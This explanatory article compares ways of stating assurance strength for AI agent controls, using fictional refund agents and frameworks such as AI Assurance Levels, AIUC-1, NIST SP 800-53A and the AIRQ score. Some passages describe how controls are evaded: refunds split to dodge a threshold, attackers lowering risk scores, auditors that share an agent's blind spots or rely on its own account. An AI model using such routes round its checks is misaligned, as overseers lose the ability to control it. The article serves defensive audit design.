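# Qualitative versus implementation-specific measures of assurance strength for AI agent controls

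## Assurance strength and two ways of stating it

Assurance strength is the degree to which evidence justifies a stated claim about a system. Auditors, certifiers and safety inspectors have long needed a way to express it, because two reports can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence, such as a week of reading documents or a year of testing. Financial auditors use the agreed terms "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, while other assessors report whatever figure or description suits what they examined. Companies that deploy AI agents now face the same choice for their safeguards, which range from a single line of code to a second AI model.

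### Agents, controls and claims

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Most current agents use a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a basic loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. Tools make mistakes more serious, because an agent that misreads a refund policy can send money through a payment system, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

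A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or correct an unwanted action by an agent, such as a spending limit, an approval step or transaction monitoring. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit the damage. They use the term "assurance activity" for work that checks whether controls operate as intended, such as auditing.

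An auditor's conclusion has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The approval control is effective" is too vague to test, but "No single refund above $500 leaves the payment service without an employee's approval" can be tested, because one such refund would disprove it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method, not yet validated in practice, for authorising AI systems, adds that evidence supports a claim only for the population, software versions, time window and conditions that the tests covered. Assurance strength therefore applies to a claim with these limits, and the same control can have strong assurance for one claim and none for another.

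### Two refund agents

Two fictional retailers each run a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Both have a policy that refunds over $500 need human approval.

Company A enforces the policy with a fixed rule in its payment service that holds any refund over $500 until an employee approves it. The rule runs outside the AI model, so no wording in a customer's message can change it. Company B uses a second AI model, which reads each request together with the customer's recent refunds and flags requests that need approval. Its designers wanted to catch a $1,200 refund split into three of $400, which Company A's rule misses.

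A failure rate suits Company B's control. The model misses some of the requests it should flag, and a tester can estimate the proportion by feeding it several hundred realistic requests. The measure works poorly for Company A, because its rule stops either every request of a given kind or none. If the tester sends only single refunds above $500, the rule stops all of them, and the 400th test repeats the same comparison as the first. If half of the test requests are split refunds, the rule fails half the time. Company B's rate also depends on the mix of requests, but there is still a proportion to estimate within each kind. An auditor learns more about Company A's control by reading the rule's code and checking that no other route leads to the payment system.

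### Control strength and risk

Control strength is how well a control resists failure or attack, and it varies independently of assurance strength. Suppose Company B tests its model on thousands of requests, an outside firm repeats the tests, and both find that the model misses a third of split refunds. Assurance is strong in this case because there is excellent evidence that the control is weak. Suppose instead that Company A's rule is flawless for single refunds, but nobody outside the team that wrote it has looked at it. The control is strong, but the assurance is weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, applies this point to whole companies, where an auditor could reach a high-assurance conclusion that the safeguards are very poor.

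Risk is different again. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency, treats risk as a function of how likely a harmful event is and how bad its effects would be. The effectiveness of controls is one influence on the likelihood, next to others such as an attacker's capability and intent. Srivastava writes the expected loss from one kind of failure as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × E(severity | harm and failure)

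For Company A, the first factor is the chance, per request, that the agent tries to issue a refund it should not. The second is the chance that the money is paid out despite the rule, and the third is the average loss when that happens. Control strength mainly affects the second factor. A bookseller and a jeweller could install the same rule, with the same evidence behind it, and face very different risks, because refunds over $500 are rare for the bookseller and routine for the jeweller. Assurance strength affects how wide a range the auditor has to leave around each factor, but is not itself a factor. More testing narrows that range without changing the control or the risk.

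Published schemes often combine these quantities. *Calculating robustness for boundary controls* (2019), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance on linking government networks of different sensitivity, defines strength as a control's potential to protect IT assets and assurance as confidence in its design, implementation and operation. It combines the two in a single "robustness level" from 1 to 5 so that a system architect can specify both before choosing a mechanism. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype with four ratings. A stage of an AI system's life is rated 1 if the assessors lacked the access to rate some part of it, and 2 if they had access and gave some part a mark of 1. A rise from 1 to 2 therefore shows that the assessors have more evidence, while further rises show better compliance.

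On Srivastava's own ladder of control assurance, which runs from L0 to L3, a control reaches L2 when its measured effectiveness meets a threshold fixed in advance. A control that misses the threshold stays at L1 with controls that nobody has measured, and only a separate record of each claim's status distinguishes them. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which deals with AI built into the operating systems of personal devices, proposes an audit record with separate fields for control maturity, evidence strength, test outcome and claim status. Without some separation of this kind, a reader cannot tell whether the control or the evidence needs improvement.

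### Words or numbers, shared or local

Anyone who states assurance strength makes two choices. The first is whether to use words or numbers. NIST's *Measurements for Information Security* defines a qualitative assessment as one that uses nonnumerical categories or levels, and keeps the word "measurement" for the process of obtaining quantitative values. The second choice is whether to use a form that many organisations share or one picked for a single implementation. All four combinations are possible, including shared numerical scales and verbal ratings specific to one implementation.

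Brundage and colleagues, for example, use shared words to define four AI Assurance Levels: limited (AAL-1), moderate, high and very high (AAL-4). AAL-1 is an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months, in which auditors access the system mainly through its ordinary programming interface and see a limited amount of non-public information. AAL-4 requires continuous verification designed to detect deliberate deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge is not yet feasible.

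*AIRQ Introduction*, from the security vendor Adversa AI, is an example of shared numbers. It scores every agent on the same list of factors, each rated from 0 to 4 and given a percentage weight. The score mainly measures exposure to attack, though it also includes an adjustment for the strength of published evidence. Numerical bands for a failure rate would be a clearer example. According to Srivastava, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10%, 1% or 0.1% takes 29, 299 or 2,995 failure-free trials, respectively. An industry could adopt those three rates as the limits of common bands, and every auditor would then report which band a control had reached.

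Named levels can also be specific to one domain. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual's working draft for an internet standard, requires each domain of agent activity to have its own ordered levels and its own test for meeting them, and leaves the number of levels open. For an agent carrying out tasks, the levels range from acting autonomously, to drafting an action for a human to confirm, to being blocked until a human authorises the action. These levels grade the assurance an action requires, not the evidence an auditor has gathered, but a company could grade audit evidence the same way.

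Srivastava gives a local number in a worked example that also concerns a fictional refund agent. Testers force 60 over-limit refund attempts against a server-side check, and none goes through. The upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.060, below the limit of 0.10 chosen beforehand for a small pilot. An earlier round of 25 attempts also had no failures, but it was not enough because the upper end was 0.137. The limit of 0.10 suits only that pilot, and Srivastava notes that a general release would need a far lower one.

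An auditor of Company A and Company B could use any of the four forms. The levels and figures below are fictional.

| Form | Company A's payment rule | Company B's flagging model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | High assurance, for single refunds | Moderate assurance, for single and split refunds |
| Shared numbers | Failure rate below 0.1%, for single refunds | Failure rate below 10%, for single and split refunds |
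| Local words | "Locked", the last of Company A's three release stages | "Pilot-ready", the second of Company B's four |
| Local numbers | All 14 routes to the payment service pass through the rule | The model missed 6 of 400 test requests |

Mixed forms exist as well. Srivastava's L2 is a shared level, but the threshold a control must meet to reach it is local.

### Who relies on the statement

A buyer choosing between the two refund agents wants to rank them, or at least rule one out, and then decide how much authority to give the one they choose. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by Resaro, a firm that sells assurance services, lists the lack of a shared language for what "good" means among the main difficulties in buying and deploying AI.

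Regulators oversee many companies with few inspectors. They decide whether a company has met a legal duty and which companies to inspect more closely. They need a statement of assurance strength that will hold up if the company disputes it.

An insurer decides whether to cover losses from the agent, on what conditions and at what price. The price depends on how often losses occur and how large they are, so an assurance level alone is not enough to set a premium, though it may be enough to decide whether to offer cover. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, recommended to the Financial Stability Board that each AI use of material or high risk should have a documented assurance conclusion specific to that deployment, followed by a decision for which someone is accountable.

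The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, must repeatedly decide whether to leave it running. Srivastava lists the options as deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. To choose, the operator needs to know which kinds of request get past the control and whether last month's tests are still valid after a software update. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

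### The opening arguments

Frameworks mostly use one form of statement and contain no argument against the others. The reasons they give, together with the refund example, still provide a reasonable case for each side on comparability, the auditor's judgement and false precision.

Comparability means that the same statement about two systems supports the same conclusion about both. A buyer has no obvious way to weigh "all 14 routes" against "6 of 400", whereas two levels assigned under the same written criteria have a known order. The Canadian guidance relies on a similar premise: what counts as strength is specific to each control, but the requirements for assurance are generally the same across controls at a given level, and common tables reduce subjectivity. A defender of local measures can answer that the order is partly an illusion, because Company A's "high" covers only single refunds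 while Company B's "moderate" also covers split ones. A buyer who ranks A above B from the levels alone is comparing ratings of different things, and would at least notice this with the local figures.

Auditors exercise judgement whichever form they use. Level criteria, the written conditions that evidence must meet before an auditor may assign a level, settle part of that judgement in public before the audit begins. A company then cannot pick the metric on which it looks best, and a second auditor can check the first one's work against the same text. The argument for implementation-specific measures is that whoever wrote the criteria had never seen the system being audited. An auditor who has seen it can look for its particular weakness, such as a bypass route at Company A or split refunds at Company B, which a common checklist might not mention. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe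 controls on similar grounds, since the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. Brundage and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by setting explicit levels and a standard process but letting auditors choose methods and metrics.

False precision is stating a result more finely than its evidence supports. The argument for qualitative levels is that little is known about how agents fail. Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026), a vendor's post, lists the missing inputs: almost no incident history, behaviour that nobody fully specified in advance, and too few comparable events to compute a rate. "Moderate" may therefore be as much as an auditor can honestly say, and a miss rate of "1.5%" tempts readers to trust the decimal place. The argument for implementation-specific figures is that readers can see how weak a number is when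 it is reported with its sample size and interval, whereas "moderate" could rest on 29 trials or 2,995. Levels can also suggest a difference that the evidence barely supports, because two controls with nearly identical evidence can fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

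## What current AI agent frameworks specify

An auditor of the two refund agents could use several published frameworks to state assurance strength. Some grade an audit of a whole company, and others grade an AI system, a set of requirements or one action by an agent. Few grade the evidence for a single control. Most of the frameworks are less than two years old, and none of the AI-specific ones is law.

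### What each framework grades

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier AI companies. They are a research proposal and have no legal or standards status. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI companies in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The levels don't cover a retailer's refund agent, for example, although an auditor could borrow the criteria.

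*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* is also a research proposal, and each of its four ratings describes an entire AI system. The researchers want a common method because it would give organisations consistent expectations and make systems comparable. They add that many organisations lack the resources to design their own.

AIUC-1 is a private standard that AIUC launched in 2025 to certify AI agents. No law requires it, but a company's customers can ask for it. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, distinguishes AIUC-1, which applies to individual agents, from ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation governs its AI.

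Zagarella's draft covers an even smaller unit, a single agent action. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has not adopted the draft, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

Three other organisations publish catalogues of controls or requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix and the accompanying *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, maintains the AI Security Verification Standard, a list of testable requirements. In 2025, NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of systems, including single agents and groups of agents. Assessors can check the catalogue's controls with a companion guide, SP 800-53A. Private companies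 use all of these voluntarily, but US federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue.

| Framework | What the result describes | Who defines the levels | Evidence behind the result | Left to the implementer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | An audit of a company | Brundage and colleagues | A duration, depth of access and set of methods for each level | The level to aim for and the exact tests |
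| *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* | A whole AI system | The researchers | Interviews, data, code and documents, marked against a common matrix | The timing of assessments and any extra standards that apply |
| AIUC-1 | One agent or agent system | AIUC, which issues a certificate | An audit of controls and quarterly technical tests | Which agent to certify, and some optional controls |
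| SP 800-53A | One control | NIST | Documents, interviews and tests | How deep and how broad the assessment should be |
| AI Security Verification Standard | A set of requirements | OWASP | A check of each requirement | The level to aim for |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | One control | No levels in the audit steps | Plans, risk assessments and test results | How much auditing the risk justifies |
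| Zagarella's draft | One action by an agent | Each domain of agent activity | Whatever meets that domain's own test | Risk scores, the number of levels and the link between them |

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use levels so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit and which assumptions nobody has tested. They are especially concerned with what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole, such as testing an AI model and then vouching for the product built around it. Auditors at higher levels have more time and access, so they can rule out more of these errors.

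| Level | Duration | Access and methods | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Access through the programming interface and some non-public information; private tests and limited simulated attacks | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
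| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to system internals, logs and staff; auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions; continuous automated monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |
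| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. They consider AAL-1 achievable now and expect AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment begins soon.

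The levels also differ in what auditors accept without checking. At AAL-1, auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Suppose Company A states that all 14 routes to its payment service pass through the refund rule. An AAL-1 auditor would mostly rely on that statement, an AAL-2 auditor would check some of the routes, and an AAL-3 auditor could inspect any route at any time.

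The criteria also cover auditor independence. A small team that discloses its conflicts of interest can carry out an AAL-1 audit, but AAL-3 auditors must be paid by someone other than the company they audit.

This combination of time, access, methods and independence makes sense for a large company, because full access is of little use to an auditor who has only a week. It fits a single control less well. An auditor could read all the code for Company A's rule in an afternoon. Full access to a system's internals belongs to AAL-3, but an afternoon is too short even for AAL-1. No level would therefore describe the auditor's evidence for the claim about single refunds, even though that evidence would be excellent.

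An assurance level also does not replace an audit's specific conclusion, since two audits at the same level can support quite different claims. In one of Brundage and colleagues' examples, an AAL-1 auditor reports finding no evidence, during a three-week evaluation, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In an AAL-2 example, the auditors reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment.

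#### Changes after the audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that a certification should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system, and define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certification would be flagged or drop to a lower level until auditors had reviewed the change. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change has to be to require a new review.

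The refund agents show why a single trigger for reassessing every control would be wasteful. If both retailers replace the AI model behind their agents, Company A's rule still holds every refund over $500, because it runs outside the model. Company B's flagging model may have a different miss rate, because the new agent may word or split requests differently. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes a more selective procedure. The company would map each change to the controls and tests it affects and reassess only those, if it can show that the rest are unaffected. AIUC's list of relevant changes includes new tools, different permissions, revised instructions to the model and altered approval thresholds.

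### One scale for access and performance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a process in which assessors first interview people in six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the communities it affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then rate the system against a "maturity matrix", which divides the system's life cycle into stages and each stage into subcategories. Each subcategory gets one rating for the process the team followed and another for the outcome, on a scale of Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.

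From these marks, the assessors give the whole system one of four ratings:

1. They did not have enough access to perform the evaluation.
2. They had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline industry expectations.
3. They had enough access, and the system meets baseline expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. They had enough access, and the system meets best practice.

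Because the lowest rating reflects missing access, reading the ratings as a ranking can mislead a buyer. Suppose Company A gives assessors everything they ask for, they find serious faults, and its system gets a 2. Company B's system gets a 1 because its model supplier refuses to let assessors see how it tests the model. The buyer would prefer Company A's system, although Company B's might be excellent.

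There is still a reason to give the lowest rating when assessors lack access. If companies could replace a bad rating with a neutral "not rated" by withholding documents, some would. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. However, their recommendation depends on the reason for the refusal, which a rating of 1 alone does not record. A separate field for access, with the reason for any gap, would keep pressure on companies to grant access without implying that the assessors had found a bad system.

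The third rating has a milder form of the same problem. "No evidence" of best practice could mean that the assessors found that the system fell short, or that they had too little material to decide. The operator would respond to the first by improving the system and to the second by collecting better records.

The researchers drew the criteria from earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems. Publishing the criteria lets other people check what a mark means. For example, one entry in the matrix covers whether a system suits the way the organisation works. A system can earn Basic for its outcome there even if it does not fit well with the business model once the necessary workflow changes are considered. The researchers treat the Basic column as their definition of baseline expectations, so a buyer who read only the final rating might expect more than the criteria require.

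The researchers tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents and on a process for allocating housing assistance, interviewing four people about the first and seven about the second. Six experts also commented after a ten-minute presentation. They call this evidence exploratory. The trials give some indication that the framework can uncover problems in different organisations, but two systems are too few to show that equal ratings mean equal assurance.

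### AIUC-1 and the AICPA certification

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and reliability. External auditors assess the controls that apply to an agent. According to Sensiba, their work includes reviewing the code, configuration and logs of the system in use. AIUC runs technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a critical review of the scheme, describes an annual audit with quarterly technical retests.

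One of AIUC's examples involves an unauthorised refund. The control is meant to ensure that the agent uses only approved tools and stays within its transaction limits. The evidence that the company has implemented it is settings that restrict the tools, limits on transactions, and records of the agent's actions. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces this requirement, the tests are mandatory and take place at least every three months. A final report records the pass criteria, the findings, any fixes and the remaining risk.

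A buyer can answer many questions from that chain of evidence because it is specific, but far fewer from a certificate alone. For example, AIUC lists human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, so a buyer cannot infer from the certificate that an employee approves large refunds. Sensiba's service page lists an audit report, the results of the technical evaluation and the certificate as outputs. Sensiba also explains that the company fixes weaknesses before certification. This is sensible, but a buyer would need the detailed results to tell whether an agent passed at once or after several rounds of repairs.

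The number of tests cannot replace those results. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI platforms had gained the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. If 900 independent tests all targeted one control and it never failed, an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate under those test conditions was below about 0.33%. But KPMG's tests covered several topics, including invented answers, unsafe content and malicious instructions hidden in text. If 900 tests were split evenly across nine topics, each topic would get 100, and 100 tests without a failure would only support a failure rate below about 3% at the same confidence. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, refers to thousands of adversarial scenarios for certification. Schellman and KPMG may be counting different things, which is another reason not to compare such totals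 directly.

*What to Make of AIUC-1* raises three further concerns. The standard does not define "AI agent", so a vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data count as part of it. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The review compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders respond that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear losses from certified agents. The strength of that incentive depends on how many certified agents AIUC insures and how much it would have to pay, compared with what it earns from certification.

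In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the US professional body for accountants, announced a joint certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, an existing type of report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. A buyer would then have an opinion on the provider's general controls and a certificate for its agent. These cover different things, and together they do not give an assurance level for any one control.

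Companies that sell audits can also claim more for a certificate than AIUC does. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the certification helps organisations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certification does not by itself show that a particular use of AI is properly configured and controlled. A buyer should rely on AIUC's narrower statement, since a company can connect a certified agent to new tools or raise its refund limit.

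### NIST's depth and coverage

SP 800-53A comes closer than the other frameworks to grading the evidence for one control. An assessor can examine documents and settings, interview staff, or test the control. The depth and coverage of each method can each be basic, focused or comprehensive.

Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is. In a basic test, the assessor looks only at the control's inputs and outputs. A focused test uses some knowledge of how the control works inside, and a comprehensive test uses substantial knowledge. Coverage is how much the assessor looks at. A basic assessment covers a representative sample, a focused one adds items that are particularly important to the control, and a comprehensive one also uses a larger sample. Organisations share these terms, but each decides how much work to do by choosing depth and coverage values according to how much assurance it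 needs.

Depth and coverage can describe the afternoon of code reading at Company A, which the AI Assurance Levels could not. The depth is comprehensive because the auditor has read the rule itself. If the auditor traces only three of the 14 routes to the payment service, the coverage is basic. Separate ratings show that the weak point is the unchecked routes, which a single grade of "moderate" would hide.

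Company B's auditor could also have full access to the flagging model, but reading a large AI model's internal numbers does not reveal what it will do with an unusual request the way reading a short rule does. The word "comprehensive" therefore describes similar effort at both companies but leaves more uncertainty at Company B. The auditor would still need to report how many test requests the model missed.

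NIST separates the finding from the assessment effort. For each point checked, the assessor reports "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Like the lowest of the four ratings, "other than satisfied" can mean either that the control has a fault or that the assessor could not get enough information, so NIST requires the assessor to give the reason in the report.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard uses levels for a different purpose. It assigns each requirement a level from 1 to 3, with basic protections at level 1 and the most demanding ones at level 3. A buyer can learn from the level how much the company set out to achieve, but not how thoroughly the verifier checked each requirement. Level 3 therefore describes control strength more than assurance strength, and the evidence behind it could be weak.

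The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines rely more on the auditor's judgement. For the control on risk-based audit planning, the auditor inspects the plans and risk assessments, evaluates whether riskier parts of the application get a suitable audit, and verifies the results, including tests of function, performance and security. The guidelines call for coverage "commensurate with risk" but don't grade the work or specify how much testing is needed, so two auditors who follow them could reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of testing.

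### A shared record with local levels

Zagarella's draft standardises what a system records when it checks an agent's action in advance. The record contains the action, the risk score and the method that produced it, the domain, the assurance required, whether the action met that requirement and on what evidence, and whether the check took place before the action. The draft does not specify the number of assurance levels, how to calculate risk, or how risk determines the level required. Zagarella argues that these choices belong to each product and are sometimes trade secrets, and that a common record would still let outsiders examine decisions from different systems in the same way.

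Two fictional records of a $1,200 refund show how far that helps.

| Field | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | $1,200, from the refund amount | 0.81, from a fraud model |
| Domain | Agent actions | Agent actions |
| Assurance required | Level 2 of 2: an employee authorises the refund | Level 2 of 4: an employee confirms a draft |
| Outcome | Met, with an approval record | Met, with a confirmation record |
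| Checked before the action | Yes | Yes |

An auditor can find the same facts in the same place at both companies, which helps when investigating a disputed refund. The levels are not comparable, because Level 2 is the strictest at Company A and the second most lenient at Company B. Zagarella recognises this and requires agreement on the domains, the levels and the tests for meeting them for two systems to work together. The draft leaves that agreement to the companies that adopt it or to a future working group.

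A record can also be accurate while the control fails. If a customer splits the $1,200 into three refunds of $400, a risk score based only on the amount will be low each time. The agent will meet the low assurance requirement, and all three records will show success. Zagarella warns that an attacker who can influence the risk score can similarly lower the requirement without causing a refusal. To check whether the control works, an auditor has to examine how the company calculates the score, which the draft does not specify.

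Zagarella includes an optional method for raising and lowering the requirement over time. A failed check immediately raises it by one level, but it falls again only after a long run of successes. The reasoning is that missing a dangerous event is worse than being too careful for a while.

The draft is not yet consistent about when an increase is required, so two companies could follow it and treat the same agent differently. One passage requires an increase after any failure. Another requires an increase when the share of passed checks drops below a lower threshold, and no change while the share stays between that threshold and an upper one. Suppose the thresholds are 95% and 99.5%, and an agent fails one of its last 100 checks. Its pass rate is 99%, so the first passage requires an increase and the second requires no change.

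### AIUC's case for deployment-specific conclusions

In a consultation response to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, AIUC recommended conclusions specific to each deployment. Each conclusion would identify the system and the limits within which it may operate, the evidence and its gaps, the remaining risks, the person accountable for the decision, and the changes that would require a new assessment. The response is not binding, and it does not ask for a particular certification scheme or a standard package of evidence.

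AIUC discloses a commercial interest in this outcome. It certifies and insures agents, so a recommendation for more assurance would create more customers for it, even if the recommendation does not mention AIUC-1. However, AIUC also insists that a certificate can inform a decision about a deployment but cannot replace it, which limits the value of its own product. The reasoning also holds without AIUC's authority. If a bookseller and a jeweller buy the same certified refund agent and set different limits, tests at the bookseller do not establish that the jeweller's settings are correct.

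The argument is about what a conclusion should cover, and it is compatible with either way of stating strength. An auditor could write a conclusion for the jeweller's agent alone and still describe the evidence with NIST's shared terms for depth and coverage. AIUC itself favours some common language, suggesting fixed labels for a system's status, such as approved, restricted or suspended, and common incident categories so that institutions can learn from one another. It also warns against relying on too few assurance providers or testing methods. If a widely used test set contained no split refunds, every agent that passed could have the same gap, and a buyer might wrongly treat their certificates as independent evidence.

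## What theory says about levels, scores and probabilities

The levels in most of these frameworks form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. An auditor knows that "high" is stronger than "moderate", but not whether the step between them is as large as the step from "limited" to "moderate". Not knowing these distances does little harm when each level is used alone, but it causes errors when a scheme combines several levels into one result.

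### What an ordinal scale permits

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual test for conclusions drawn from an ordinal scale. The labels on such a scale show only order, so a sound conclusion must still hold if you replace them with other labels in the same order. "X is at a higher level than Y" passes this test, as do the number of controls at each level and the lowest and highest levels. Conclusions based on averages and weighted sums often fail it.

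Suppose auditors rate the coverage and depth of their work from 1 to 3, instead of using NIST's basic, focused and comprehensive. Assessment X, the code review at Company A that left most routes to the payment service unchecked, has levels (1, 3), with coverage listed first. Assessment Y, at Company B, has levels (2, 2).

| Label given to the top level | Average for X | Average for Y | Higher average |
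|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2 | X |
| 2.5 | 1.75 | 2 | Y |

All three rows have the same evidence and keep the levels in the same order. They differ only in the label, which was chosen without measuring anything.

In every row, Y ranks above X under a rule that compares their lowest levels and below X under one that compares their highest. Both rules pass Stevens's test, so we have to choose between them based on the purpose of the assessment. An attacker will look for the route that nobody checked, which is a reason to care about the lowest level.

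The steps on a particular scale may be roughly equal, which would make the error from averaging levels small, but someone has to show that they are. The distances between failure-rate limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% are known, and an auditor could calculate with the rates themselves. The levels "basic", "focused" and "comprehensive" have no unit for measuring the distance between them.

### Adversa's AIRQ score

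A semi-quantitative score is a number calculated from ordered judgements. In the AIRQ score from Adversa AI, the final step is this formula:

AIRQ = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A is the attack surface, or how easily an attacker can compromise the agent, and B is the blast radius, or how much damage a compromised agent can do. Both run from 1 to 10 and come from weighted averages of ratings. D measures the agent's defences and runs from 0 to 15. It is the sum of five ratings from 0 to 3, for input checks, isolation, limits on actions, output checks and monitoring. Adversa treats a D of 7 as adequate, and at that value the score equals B.

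Suppose two fictional agents both have an A of 6 and a B of 6. The first has defence ratings of 3, 3, 1, 0 and 0, so it has no output checks and no monitoring. The second has 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 7, and both agents score 6.00. If Adversa had labelled its top defence level 4 instead of 3 and kept the rest of the formula, the first agent would score 6.94. With a label of 2.5, it would score 5.53 and drop from Adversa's "Minimal Risk" band to its "Low Risk" band. The second agent would score 6.00 in both cases.

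Adversa rounds the score to two decimal places so that readers can reproduce it by hand. This is much more precise than the evidence supports because, as Adversa acknowledges, its weights reflect an editorial judgement and two raters may give the same agent different ratings.

The formula also doubles an agent's score when the damage it can do doubles, if A and D stay fixed. With an A of 5 and no defences, an agent with a blast radius of 10 scores 5.00, or "Low Risk", while an agent that could do half as much damage scores 2.50, or "Critical Risk". Adversa describes the score as the amount of capability an organisation can take on, which explains why more powerful agents score higher. A buyer who read the score as a safety rating would choose the more dangerous of these two agents.

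The defence ratings also combine a control's strength with the evidence for it. A control can get a 3 if outsiders can verify it, a 2 if the vendor documents it in technical detail, and a 1 if raters can only infer it from the agent's design. A strong control that the vendor keeps private can therefore get a 1, which Adversa accepts as a deliberate incentive for openness.

Adversa makes exceptions to its averages because one serious weakness can be averaged out. An agent that takes in untrusted content, can read private data and can send data out gets an A of at least 4.8, whatever its weighted average. An approval control that a user can bypass in one step gets at most a 1, however detailed its permissions are.

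### The weakest-link rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, base a grading scheme on that concern. They grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes, called principal, substrate and evidence. The first is who controls and pays the auditor. The second is whether the auditor's AI shares components with the agent under audit, since two systems built on the same model tend to miss the same things. The third is who could have altered the records.

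| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model family, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, with an outside witness, that expose later changes |
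| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware that proves which software ran |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the agent's own model and relies on the agent's own account, the grades are 3, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, but the overall grade is 0.

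Ghanem and Al-Bander argue for the rule by considering someone who wants an undeserved favourable opinion of the agent. That person needs to defeat only one axis, because a captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor with the same blind spots will miss the fault, and altered records can support any conclusion. Strength on the other two axes does not help, so an average would overstate the audit's assurance.

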